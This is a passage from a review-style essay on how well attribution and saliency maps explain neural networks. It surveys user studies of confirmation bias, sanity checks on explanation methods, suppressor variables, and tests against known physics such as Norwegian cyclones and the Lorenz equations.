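Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer were less confident in the explanations and models, and less willing to deploy the models. But these correlations were weak (−0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model), and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis beforehand.

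A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that practitioners can do worse with explanations than without them. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 practitioners a similar task with the same census data. Those who received ready-made plots spent about a fifth as long on the task as a control group without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Some of the time difference comes from the design, since the control group had to find or write code for any plots they wanted, but the design less easily explains the loss of accuracy. The researchers think people settle for an answer that seems good enough, and that they can get one quickly from a plot. Interactive tools, which the researchers had expected to encourage more careful thought, didn't help. Accurate answers tended to come from people who felt less confident and more sceptical.

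### What more skill changed

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at expertise in data science in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They sorted 23 people into 12 experts and 11 novices, mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge, and watched them use SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions.

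The novices built their analysis around SHAP. They went through the plots one by one, returned to them before answering and seldom checked them against anything else. Some trusted the plots more than their own intuition. As a result, a misreading could go uncorrected. One novice recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, while another correctly read the reverse.

The experts began with the data and formed their own hypotheses, then used SHAP to check them. They asked how the scores were calculated, wrote their own code and compared SHAP's output with what they already knew. Much of this is what a careful scientist should do, but the experts often dismissed output they didn't like, and many stopped consulting some of the plots once they felt they understood enough. One expert described looking at the explanations and trying to "justify it against my intuition".

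Several experts also saw signs of a problem in the data or the model but blamed SHAP for it. They treated a real fault that the explanation had revealed as a reason to ignore the explanation. Only two correctly distinguished the method from the data and model it was describing.

The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. The groups were so small and varied that the gap could easily be chance. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that expertise gave a large advantage on this task. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that the novices did well because they inspected the plots more thoroughly.

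The study has limits. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the experts were not veterans, and the sessions lasted little more than an hour. The researchers had to discard their first round of recruits after finding that most knew far less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the sessions. Expertise here also means skill in data science, not knowledge of shipwrecks.

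The new study shows more clearly than the work from 2020 and 2024 how the errors change with skill. Novices tend to trust the tool too readily, while experts tend to trust their own judgment. A climate scientist who has learned machine learning has expertise in both fields, and so may have two reasons to prefer the expected answer.

### Explanations designed to please

If readers judge explanations by their expectations, someone who knows those expectations should be able to get them to trust a bad model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tried to do this. They describe their 47 participants as domain experts in law and criminal justice, but all were law students. Sixteen reported in-depth knowledge of how judges decide on bail, and the rest had some familiarity.

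The researchers first asked participants which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or reoffend. Participants objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and left out the two facts participants most wanted.

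They also produced three explanations of this model, each a short set of if-then rules. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the participants saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---:|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
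| Explanation with only the two wanted facts | 88% |

The explanations agreed with the model's predictions in 97% to 99% of cases, so the difference in trust can't come from how well they matched the model. They could match its predictions without mentioning race or gender because other facts about a defendant are correlated with both. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the agreement can even be perfect when an explanation names the wrong input. Suppose that two inputs always have the same value, and the model gives a positive answer when the second is at least zero. An explanation that uses the first input instead will match every prediction.

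Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is too large to put down to chance. It is less clear that the students were biased. The researchers warned them that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the students could not see what an explanation left out. Of six other participants who could explore several explanations of the model, only one trusted it.

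The experiment shows how strongly trust can depend on whether the right names appear. An analyst who keeps the most familiar-looking of several attribution maps may similarly end up confirming what climate scientists expect, even though no one designs the maps to do that.

### Researchers who noticed the habit in themselves

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people online to judge whether answers to questions about short passages of text were correct. Half the answers were wrong. Depending on their group, participants saw words in the passage highlighted by Integrated Gradients, by a version of LRP or by other people, or they saw a written explanation or no explanation. The researchers told everyone that an AI had produced all of it.

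People rated the human highlighting as more helpful than the machine highlighting, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale when compared with Integrated Gradients. But it didn't help them judge the answers correctly, which they did 72% of the time with human highlighting, 81% with Integrated Gradients and 79% with no explanation. These differences were not significant. Across the study, participants accepted 95% of the correct answers but caught only 52% of the wrong ones.

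Participants who trusted the AI more did worse (a correlation of −0.38). This is partly an effect of the experiment's design, since distrusting the AI helps when half its answers are wrong.

Pafla and colleagues suggest that people compare a map with the words they would have highlighted themselves, and think well of it if the two match. They call this "explanation confirmation bias" and admit to it themselves. When they reviewed the machine-made maps before the experiment, they considered a map good if it highlighted the words they would have chosen, and felt disappointed and frustrated if it didn't. They had also decided to show only the 15 highest-scoring words in each map, hoping to make the maps look more human. Their expectations clearly influenced how the maps were displayed, though they were open about the choice and had a sensible reason for it.

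The experiment didn't test the bias directly, because the researchers never recorded what each participant expected to see. A simpler explanation for the ratings is that people may find machine highlighting harder to read, because it tends to be scattered across the passage. In line with this, participants took longer with the Integrated Gradients maps and rated a plain highlight of the answer about as helpful as the human highlighting.

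### Effects that turned out small or absent

A scientist who sees several convincing maps first might become too trusting to notice later faults. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested this kind of order effect with 713 people online, far more than in any other experiment described here. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face. As in the study of doctors, there was no real classifier. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

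In the first experiment, some participants saw mostly wrong boxes in the first half and mostly correct ones in the second. Others saw the reverse, and a third group saw a steady mixture. The order made almost no difference to how accurately people placed the boxes. It had a small effect on difficult images with wrong boxes, where people who had seen most of the errors early placed final boxes that overlapped with the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. All three groups reported nearly identical trust.

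In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed the researchers had updated the model in between. The quality of the first session had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with the model in the second session or said they trusted it.

This is good evidence that first impressions don't always matter much, but the task was unusually favourable because the participants knew that the box should surround a face and could look for the face themselves. Someone reading an attribution map of the ocean can't tell by looking at the picture what the network used. The participants' expectations about the classifier also came from a few minutes of practice, while a scientist's expectations about the physics may come from decades of work.

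The wider evidence on whether such maps help people is mixed. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. Some found that maps improved people's performance, but many found no effect or harm. Müller notes that maps have often increased people's trust without improving their performance. They can also lead people to misinterpret which features matter, for which Müller cites *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), among others. Müller found little evidence on how the effects depend on the people who read the maps, including their expertise.

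### The experiment nobody here has run

None of these studies is a controlled experiment on physical scientists reading attribution maps from their own field. The participants were doctors, students, data scientists and members of the public, and most spent an hour or less with a model that someone else had supplied or made up. A climate scientist knows the data well, has to convince reviewers and may spend months with a network. Those conditions might reduce the bias, or give the scientist more reasons to want a particular map.

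The butterfly result is the best reason to expect the bias in climate science too, because so little knowledge was enough to produce it. But an experiment with climate scientists is still needed. Researchers could train networks on artificial climate data, so that they know what each network relies on, and then show climate scientists a mixture of faithful and unfaithful maps, some of which match the textbook. As with the doctors, the researchers would measure how much a match with the textbook raises trust in a network when the scientist has been given good evidence that the map is unfaithful.

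## Can a map look physically right and still misdescribe the model?

Han and colleagues drew the highlighting for their doctors by hand, so their experiment couldn't show whether real explanation methods produce maps that look right but misdescribe the model. One way to find out is to wreck a network on purpose and see whether its maps change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this with several popular methods. (Image researchers often call an attribution map a saliency map.)

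### Scrambling the network

They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the layer nearest the output and moving toward the input. At each stage they recomputed the maps for the same photographs. By the last stage none of the learned weights remained, so a map that depends on what the network had learned should have looked very different.

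In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps couldn't be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

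Gradient maps changed a great deal in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, a coarser method that works with the network's last convolutional layer instead of individual pixels. Guided Backpropagation did much worse, because its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. It computes a gradient but discards the negative values at each step back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive outlines. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's maps by those from Guided Backpropagation, failed in the same way.

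In Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps of one bird photograph, the bird's shape was still visible after several stages of randomizing the model's layers, but the scores did not keep their signs. The rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, although it stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs. Someone comparing the original and new maps would see the same bird in both and could easily miss that they differed in which parts of it they showed as supporting the prediction.

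### Why a method can trace the edges of its input

Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines with a very small convolutional network, which slides a single filter, three pixels wide and three high, across the whole image. At each position, a unit passes on the filter's response if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In a uniform patch of sky, the units are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, some units are on and others off, so the gradient changes, even if the filter is random.

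Input×Gradient maps resemble the input for a simpler reason, which is that the method multiplies the input by the gradient. The background of a handwritten digit is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit shows up even for a network trained on shuffled labels. The tropical Pacific can stand out in El Niño months for the same reason.

An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a person who takes such edges for an explanation risks confirmation bias. The risk is probably no smaller in meteorology, because the sharp edges in a weather map are often fronts, coastlines and the borders of storms, which a meteorologist would expect a good network to use.

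Careful researchers have also relied on this kind of impression. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) criticise the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients for saying that its results "make intuitive sense". The paper's example was a translation system in which the German word "und" got most of its score from "and". They object that the system might have relied on something else, in which case a method that revealed this would have looked worse.

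### Objections to the test

Even an untrained network can extract some useful information from an image. Mucsányi and colleagues note that a random network can reach 4% accuracy on a task with 1,000 types of object if only its last layer is trained, where guessing would give 0.1%. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this makes the scrambling test unfair on some tasks. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. Their maps could then be similar and both be correct.

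Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of an image than a random one. In one, they added shapes to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the change and another to identify the digit. Both networks were 99% accurate. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for the random ones, as did the plain gradient. The evidence is a set of example maps that readers judge by eye, so their expectations could affect what they see. But the examples are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

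Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A method scores well if its maps change a lot after scrambling the model's weights. They prove that random maps score close to the best possible on the usual measure of similarity. The test therefore favours gradient methods, whose maps are often noisy.

They also show that scrambling the upper layers can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Some networks have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers scrambled single layers of one such network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed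 similar too.

In a separate test, Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, almost the reverse of the order in the scrambling test. Several of these researchers helped invent LRP. They concede that covering patches is also an imperfect test, but their proof about noise doesn't depend on it.

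None of the critics rejects the idea that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a pass-or-fail check, while Yona and Greenfeld think it may be too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new method.

The objections defend a whole method better than they defend an individual map. If a map of the tropical Pacific looks the same for a trained network and a scrambled one, it may describe both correctly, as Yona and Greenfeld say. But it isn't diagnostic in Nickerson's sense, so a scientist can't use it as evidence that training taught the network any physics.

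### Circles, squares and a known answer

Scrambling can show that a map doesn't depend on the network, but not how close the map is to the correct one. To measure that, Mamalakis and colleagues built a task simple enough that they could work out the correct map themselves. They generated images of 65 by 65 pixels containing circular and square frames of random number, size and position. Pixels in a frame had a value of 1, and all others had a value of 0. The network had to classify each image by which kind of frame covered more pixels.

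If the network classifies an image as "circles" and the baseline is a blank image, the correct attribution counts each pixel in a circular frame toward that answer, counts each pixel in a square frame equally against it, and gives the empty background a value of zero. The researchers trained the network on 450,000 images, an unrealistically large number, so that it would learn the task almost perfectly. It classified just over 99% of another 50,000 images correctly. Any large difference between a map and the correct attribution would therefore be mostly due to the method.

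The methods still disagreed about the same prediction. The table shows the approximate correlation between the maps of the example images and the correct attribution, along with three faults the researchers looked for.

| Method | Correlation with correct attribution | Loses the sign | Prone to gradient noise | Ignores zero inputs |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| LRP, composite rule | 0.8–0.9 | No | No | Yes |
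| LRP, composite rule with flat step | 0.7 | No | No | No |
| Input×Gradient | 0.5–0.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 | No | Yes | No |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 | Yes | No | No |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |

Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values layer by layer, and PatternAttribution tries to separate the useful part of an input from distracting information. LRP's composite rule passes back only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, but both positive and negative ones in the layers nearest the output. The flat step spreads each score evenly over the inputs in the lowest layer, which makes the map coarser.

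The method at the bottom of the table is the clearest case of a map that looks right but misdescribes the model. Its maps were smooth, with every frame highlighted and the background blank, and a reader might well have picked them as the best. But when the network answered "circles", they gave positive scores to the square frames, which were evidence against that answer. The rule divides each score into positive shares, so every input gets the same sign as the output. When the researchers asked why the network had rejected "squares", all the frames turned negative.

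These maps revealed little about the network, because they matched the correct attribution about as well as a tracing of the shapes would have. One of the example images had 342 pixels in its circular frame and 255 in its square ones. Colouring every frame pixel the same, without consulting the network, would have given a correlation of about 0.14 with the correct attribution. For another example, with 180 circular pixels and 270 square ones, the correlation would have been about 0.19.

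Gradient noise is easier to see. In a deep network, the gradient can vary so erratically between neighbouring inputs that it resembles white noise, a problem called gradient shattering. This network had fewer than ten layers, and its gradient-based maps were speckled but readable.

The third fault is why subtracting 1 from every input changed so many of the maps. The shift gave the frames the value 0 and the background −1. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and most versions of LRP then left the bodies of the frames blank and highlighted only their perimeters, as if the network did not use the frames themselves. For Integrated Gradients, at least, the baseline is part of the cause. The baseline was an image of all zeros, which represented an empty picture before the shift and a completely filled one after it. The scores were correct for that baseline, though few analysts would have chosen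 it deliberately.

The benchmark has a weakness because its correct attribution describes the task, which the network only approximates. A network can identify which shape covers more area without giving every pixel exactly equal weight, so some of the mismatch may be real behaviour that the maps showed accurately. However, a network with 99% accuracy is very unlikely to have treated squares as evidence for circles. Tests against physical equations have a similar weakness.

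### Atmospheric rivers

Mamalakis and colleagues no longer had a correct attribution to check explanations against when they studied their network for counting atmospheric rivers. They also had far less data. Experts had marked 456 days of a climate simulation, which the researchers cut into 2,370 segments for training and 366 for testing. The network used two components of the wind and the amount of water vapour to classify each segment as having no rivers, one, or two or more, and it was right 62% of the time.

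This network was almost twice as deep as the one for the frames, and the noise got much worse. The network correctly classified a segment with two rivers, but the researchers could draw no reliable conclusion from the gradient, Input×Gradient or Integrated Gradients maps. Composite LRP and Deep SHAP highlighted the winds associated with the two rivers. The map that matched the experts' marks so well came from the composite rule with the flat step, which spreads relevance evenly and so can't distinguish wind from water vapour.

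The frames help a scientist decide how much weight to give each of these maps. The positive-only rule also highlighted the right winds, but it had highlighted every frame too, so its agreement adds little. Composite LRP is more credible, but it got its high score on a nearly perfect network, and this network was wrong on more than a third of the test segments. Such a network may often rely on something other than the rivers, and one sensible-looking map of a correct answer can't rule that out.

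### Testing the stories people tell about maps

A map can also be accurate about pixels and still mislead a person about what the model is doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied this with programs that learn to play Atari games by trial and error. They reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about such a program. In all 46, the researchers treated bright areas as what the program was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims. One claim was that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show this to be false.

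Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in three parts: which objects are bright, what the program has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then change the objects and check whether the program behaves as claimed. Most saliency methods instead change the picture, for example by blurring a patch, which can produce a screen that the game would never show. The researchers tested three hypotheses using versions of the games that let them move objects or change the score directly.

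The best-known example came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so the ball can get behind it. The tunnel was bright on the maps, which suggested that the program had learned to aim for it. If so, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should have been about as bright. But the tunnel became less prominent when the researchers moved the bricks to the left, and more prominent when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The program may still have aimed at some tunnels, but their brightness depended heavily on their position.

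The second hypothesis came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as bright on the map as the player's character, so the program might have been using the score to find its way around the board. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The program played worse, to different degrees, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The map arguably showed correctly that the score affected the program, but not how, and it looked much the same whether the program was playing well or badly.

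For the third, the researchers had noticed that enemies in Amidar seemed to get brighter on the map as they approached the player, as if the program had learned to watch for nearby threats. Measurements over 1,000 frames mostly contradicted this. One of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), but the correlation nearly disappeared when the researchers moved that enemy themselves.

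The tests supported none of the three hypotheses as stated. Atrey and colleagues tested only these three, which they chose after watching the maps for popular or interesting behaviour, so their results don't show that the 46 published claims are all false. The researchers did show how easily a person can see a pattern in a map, give it a sensible explanation and be wrong. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

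### When the correct map looks wrong

The opposite error can happen even with a perfect model and an accurate map. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) attribute this error to a common kind of input called a suppressor variable in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A suppressor variable has no relation to the outcome, but a model can use it to remove noise from another input. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. Age then improves the prediction without being a sign of the disease.

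The simplest version has two inputs. Imagine a satellite that measures an ocean signal $s$, which is $+1$ in El Niño and $-1$ in La Niña. Airborne dust adds an error $n$ to the measurement, and a second sensor measures only that error. Suppose also that dust is equally common in both phases. Then

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The second input alone can't distinguish El Niño from La Niña. But if $n$ follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3, subtracting the second input from the first raises a model's accuracy from about 63% to 100%. The best model therefore has a weight of $1$ on the first input and $-1$ on the second.

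We can compute Input×Gradient scores for two El Niño months with opposite errors. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same scores here if the baseline is zero.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score for ocean sensor | Score for dust sensor | Prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Error of $+3$ | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Error of $-3$ | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

In the second month, the map appears to show the dust sensor as evidence for El Niño and the ocean sensor as evidence against it. The scores describe the model's arithmetic exactly, but an oceanographer who knows that dust has nothing to do with El Niño would reasonably find them absurd. They might decide that the method is broken, or that the model has learned a spurious correlation, and remove the dust sensor. Accuracy would then fall from 100% to 63%.

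The suppressor can get even more weight if the two inputs contain related but not identical noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the best model for this case. Up to an overall scale, it computes

$$x_1 - c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\,x_2$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in each input and $c$ is the correlation between them. The second term is the best guess at the noise in $x_1$, given $x_2$. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in the first input is three times as large, the useless-looking input gets 2.4 times the weight of the informative one. Keeping only the highest-scoring inputs would therefore not solve the problem.

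### Should the second input count as important?

Wilming and colleagues say a method shouldn't give credit to a suppressor, because under their definition an input can be important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. They show that the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and several other methods do give suppressors credit. A few methods give them a score of zero, including Pattern, which measures how each input varies together with the model's output. These methods use the statistics of the data as well as the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also treats credit for a suppressor as an error to remove.

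Their case rests on how people use maps. A scientist looking for new physics will probably assume a bright region is connected with the outcome, and a doctor may try to treat whatever the map highlights. A suppressor would mislead either of them. The usual tests of faithfulness wouldn't reveal the mistake, because removing $x_2$ does make the predictions worse.

But a map that gave the dust sensor zero would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what happens if that sensor fails. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the target, and argues that a feature should count as important only if it has the second. No experiment on the model can settle this, because it is a choice about what "importance" should mean. If the question is only whether a map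 is faithful to the model, giving the dust sensor credit seems right.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) also objects that the statistical definition looks at variables one at a time, so it misses information they carry only in combination. Suppose it rains whenever two winds blow in the same direction, east or west, and stays dry whenever they differ. If each wind is equally likely to blow either way, independently of the other, neither is associated with rain on its own. The definition would then treat both as unimportant, although together they determine whether it rains. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a simple linear case and that more complex ones need clearer definitions.

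Whichever definition a scientist prefers, the map alone can't show why the model uses the dust sensor. If dust was more common during El Niño in the training data, the model may be using it as a clue to the phase, and could fail in years when that pattern changes. If dust was equally common in both phases, the model is correcting an error, and the scientist should leave the model as it is. The map can have a bright spot in the same place in both cases, so to tell them apart the scientist needs to know how the data came about, including how the inputs are correlated.

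## When is physical knowledge a fair test of an explanation?

As the dust sensor example shows, scientists sometimes need physics to interpret a map. Physics can also reveal that a model is bad when the map alone would not, so ignoring physics for fear of bias would be a mistake.

Suppose a network forecasts a storm over France 36 hours ahead, and the explanation map highlights a patch of the South Pacific. Even a jet-stream wind of 50 metres per second carries air only about 6,500 km in that time, less than half the distance. Probably the network has learned a coincidence in its training data, or the explanation method has highlighted the wrong place. The meteorologist doesn't know which, but has good reason to investigate before anyone relies on the forecast.

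This expectation is useful because it rests on a firm limit. Most expectations are looser. For example, a meteorologist expects areas of low pressure to matter for rain in Norway, but a network could sensibly use the high pressure that steers them. A map that fails a loose expectation is weaker evidence of a fault. Even a firm expectation can mislead if the network is using a suppressor variable.

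A physical expectation is a fair test if the scientist writes it down before seeing the maps, measures how well the maps meet it, and works out how often they would meet it by chance. The last step is the easiest to forget. Finding that 93% of maps highlight a cyclone is impressive if unrelated maps would do so 20% of the time, but nearly worthless if they would do so 90% of the time.

### Following cyclones to Norway

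Guillaume-Castel and colleagues came close to a fair test. They chose heavy rain in western Norway because meteorologists know what mainly causes it. Cyclones cross the North Atlantic and push moist air up against the mountains. The researchers required regions of high relevance to correspond to cyclones in the input data. This is more demanding than checking whether a map highlights the tropical Pacific, because cyclones move and the highlighted regions have to move with them.

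The network received daily maps of sea-level pressure and wind at a height of about 1.5 km, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each 117 km wide. It estimated the probability of heavy rain for that day and each of the next six. Heavy rain meant a regional average above 23.2 mm, which happens on 5% of days. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant guess scores 0.05, the network scored 0.60 for the same day, 0.15 for three days ahead and 0.11 for six.

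The researchers computed LRP maps for all 840 days of heavy rain between 1979 and 2024, at all seven lead times. In each map they looked for patches where every cell had more than 0.1% of the positive relevance, about 16 times an even share. They ignored patches with less than 10% of the relevance, and matched each remaining patch to a cyclone if any part of it lay within 500 km of the cyclone's centre. A tracking program had already located the cyclones from the pressure data, so nobody had to judge a match by eye.

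| Days before the rain | Predictions matched to a cyclone |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 34% |

A decline makes physical sense because many of the cyclones that brought the rain didn't exist several days earlier. When the researchers traced the cyclones from the same-day matches back in time, the number that already existed fell in much the same way.

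### How many matches would chance produce?

The tracking program found an average of 17 low-pressure systems a day on this grid, so some patches would land near one by accident. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues report no rate for such accidents, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that a round patch of radius $r$ kilometres lands anywhere on the grid, and that $n$ lows are scattered at random over an area of $A$ square kilometres. The chance of a match is then

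$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n\pi(500 + r)^2}{A}\right)$$

With $n = 17$ and $A$ about 224 million, the chance is 6% for a single point, 21% for a patch of radius 500 km and 41% for one of radius 1,000 km. The true figures are somewhat higher because the map projection stretches distances far from the pole.

These rates are far below 93%. But at lead times of four days or more, the network's match rates of 30% to 37% are no better than a fairly large patch could achieve by chance. Chance might also explain why the network had slightly more matches at longer lead times than the backward tracking predicted, although the researchers suggest it may have used related cyclones. They limit their main conclusions to the first three or four days.

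Randomly scattered patches are also too easy a comparison. Cyclones cluster along the North Atlantic storm track, and there is usually one nearby when heavy rain falls in western Norway. A network that used only the wind off the Norwegian coast would therefore produce a patch near a cyclone on most rainy days, even if it couldn't recognise a cyclone anywhere else. A fairer comparison would leave each patch where it is and replace that day's cyclones with those from another rainy day in the same season. The difference between the match rates for the original and replacement cyclones would show how closely the maps follow individual cyclones.

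The study does offer indirect evidence that the matches were not due to chance. The matched cyclones were unusually deep, with a median central pressure of 969 hPa, compared with 997 hPa for all the tracked lows. When the researchers averaged the maps around the matched cyclones, the relevance for pressure peaked at the centre, and the relevance for wind peaked about 500 km away, ahead of the cyclone and to the right of its path, where winds are often strongest.

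A map wouldn't emphasise deep cyclones or trace their structure by chance alone, but it might do both simply by highlighting large anomalies. Deep cyclones are large anomalies in pressure and wind, and the version of LRP used here ignored zero inputs in the test with circles and squares.

The locations are harder to dismiss. Matched cyclones were mostly near Norway on the day of the rain and farther west at earlier lead times, as expected if they were moving toward Norway. Hardly any were in the Pacific, which also has plenty of deep cyclones. A map that highlighted any large anomaly should have included some of those.

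There is therefore good evidence that the network relied on weather in the right part of the Atlantic up to about three days ahead, but weaker evidence that it recognised individual cyclones. The researchers could test the second claim by putting maps from an untrained copy of the network through the same matching procedure, or by explaining days when a deep cyclone passed but little rain fell, as they explained only days with heavy rain. They also acknowledge that they chose inputs likely to help the network learn about cyclones and left out others that affect rain, such as moisture.

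### An answer computed from the equations

A test like the Norwegian one still compares maps with a belief about what causes rain. Higgs and colleagues replaced the belief with a calculation by using a system whose equations they knew exactly. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

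The three variables trace a path shaped like a butterfly's wings, looping around one wing for a while before crossing to the other. Two nearby starting points on a wing stay close together for some time, but near the crossing region, a tiny difference can determine which wing the system visits next.

The researchers trained a small network to forecast the three variables 0.25 time units ahead, which takes 25 steps of the equations. Its forecasts accounted for nearly all the variation ($R^2 = 0.9999$).

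Higgs and colleagues then worked out what each type of explanation would show if the network had learned the physics exactly. Let $J_{ji}$ be the rate at which the true forecast of variable $j$ changes when the starting value of variable $i$ changes slightly. They computed $J_{ji}$ from the equations, without using the network, and substituted it for the network's gradient in the formula for each family of methods.

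| Method family | Methods tested | Physical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | $J_{ji}(x)$ |
| Attribution with a baseline fixed by the method | Input×Gradient, three versions of LRP | $x_i\,J_{ji}(x)$ |
| Attribution with a baseline chosen by the user | Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values | $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 J_{ji}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$ |

In these formulas, $x$ is the whole starting state and $x'$ is the baseline. Only the first reference is a standard quantity in meteorology. The researchers devised the other two to compare each method with the physical version of the quantity it computes.

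They compared the methods with the references at 500 points along the path, and each family scored highest against its own reference. How much this mattered depended on the measure of agreement.

| Measure of agreement | Family's own reference | Another family's reference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of scores with the correct sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation between the sizes of the scores | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

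The correlations with each family's own reference leave out the version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, which matched less well.

A scientist who checked only the signs could compare a map with the wrong reference and still find it right about 70% of the time. The signs overlap because all three references share the Lorenz equations, which fix the signs. Higgs and colleagues also checked how often a method picked the most influential of the three variables, which a random guess would do a third of the time. They recommend reading several measures together.

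An oceanographer who knows how sensitive El Niño is to a small change in the currents can use that knowledge to test a gradient map. It is a poor test of a SHAP map, though, because a SHAP map would differ from the known sensitivity even if the network had learned the ocean's behavior perfectly.

### Good forecasts with the wrong slopes

Higgs and colleagues found that explanations matched the physics less well where the network's forecasts were more accurate, contrary to what one might expect. Forecast errors were smallest on the wings, where the explanations departed most from their references. In the crossing region, the explanations were better even though the forecasts were worse.

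They measured this with the ratio of the fastest to the slowest growth of small differences at each point. The higher the ratio, the more one direction of change dominates. As the ratio rose, the mismatch between explanation and reference fell for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast error tended to rise, though the correlation was only 0.23. The network was accurate nearly everywhere, so its forecasts are "best" or "worst" only relative to each other.

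On the wings, small differences hardly grow, so a network can be wrong about how each input affects the outcome and still forecast well. Near the crossing region, small differences grow quickly, and a network that gets their direction wrong will make visible errors. To forecast well there, it has to learn more of the true dynamics.

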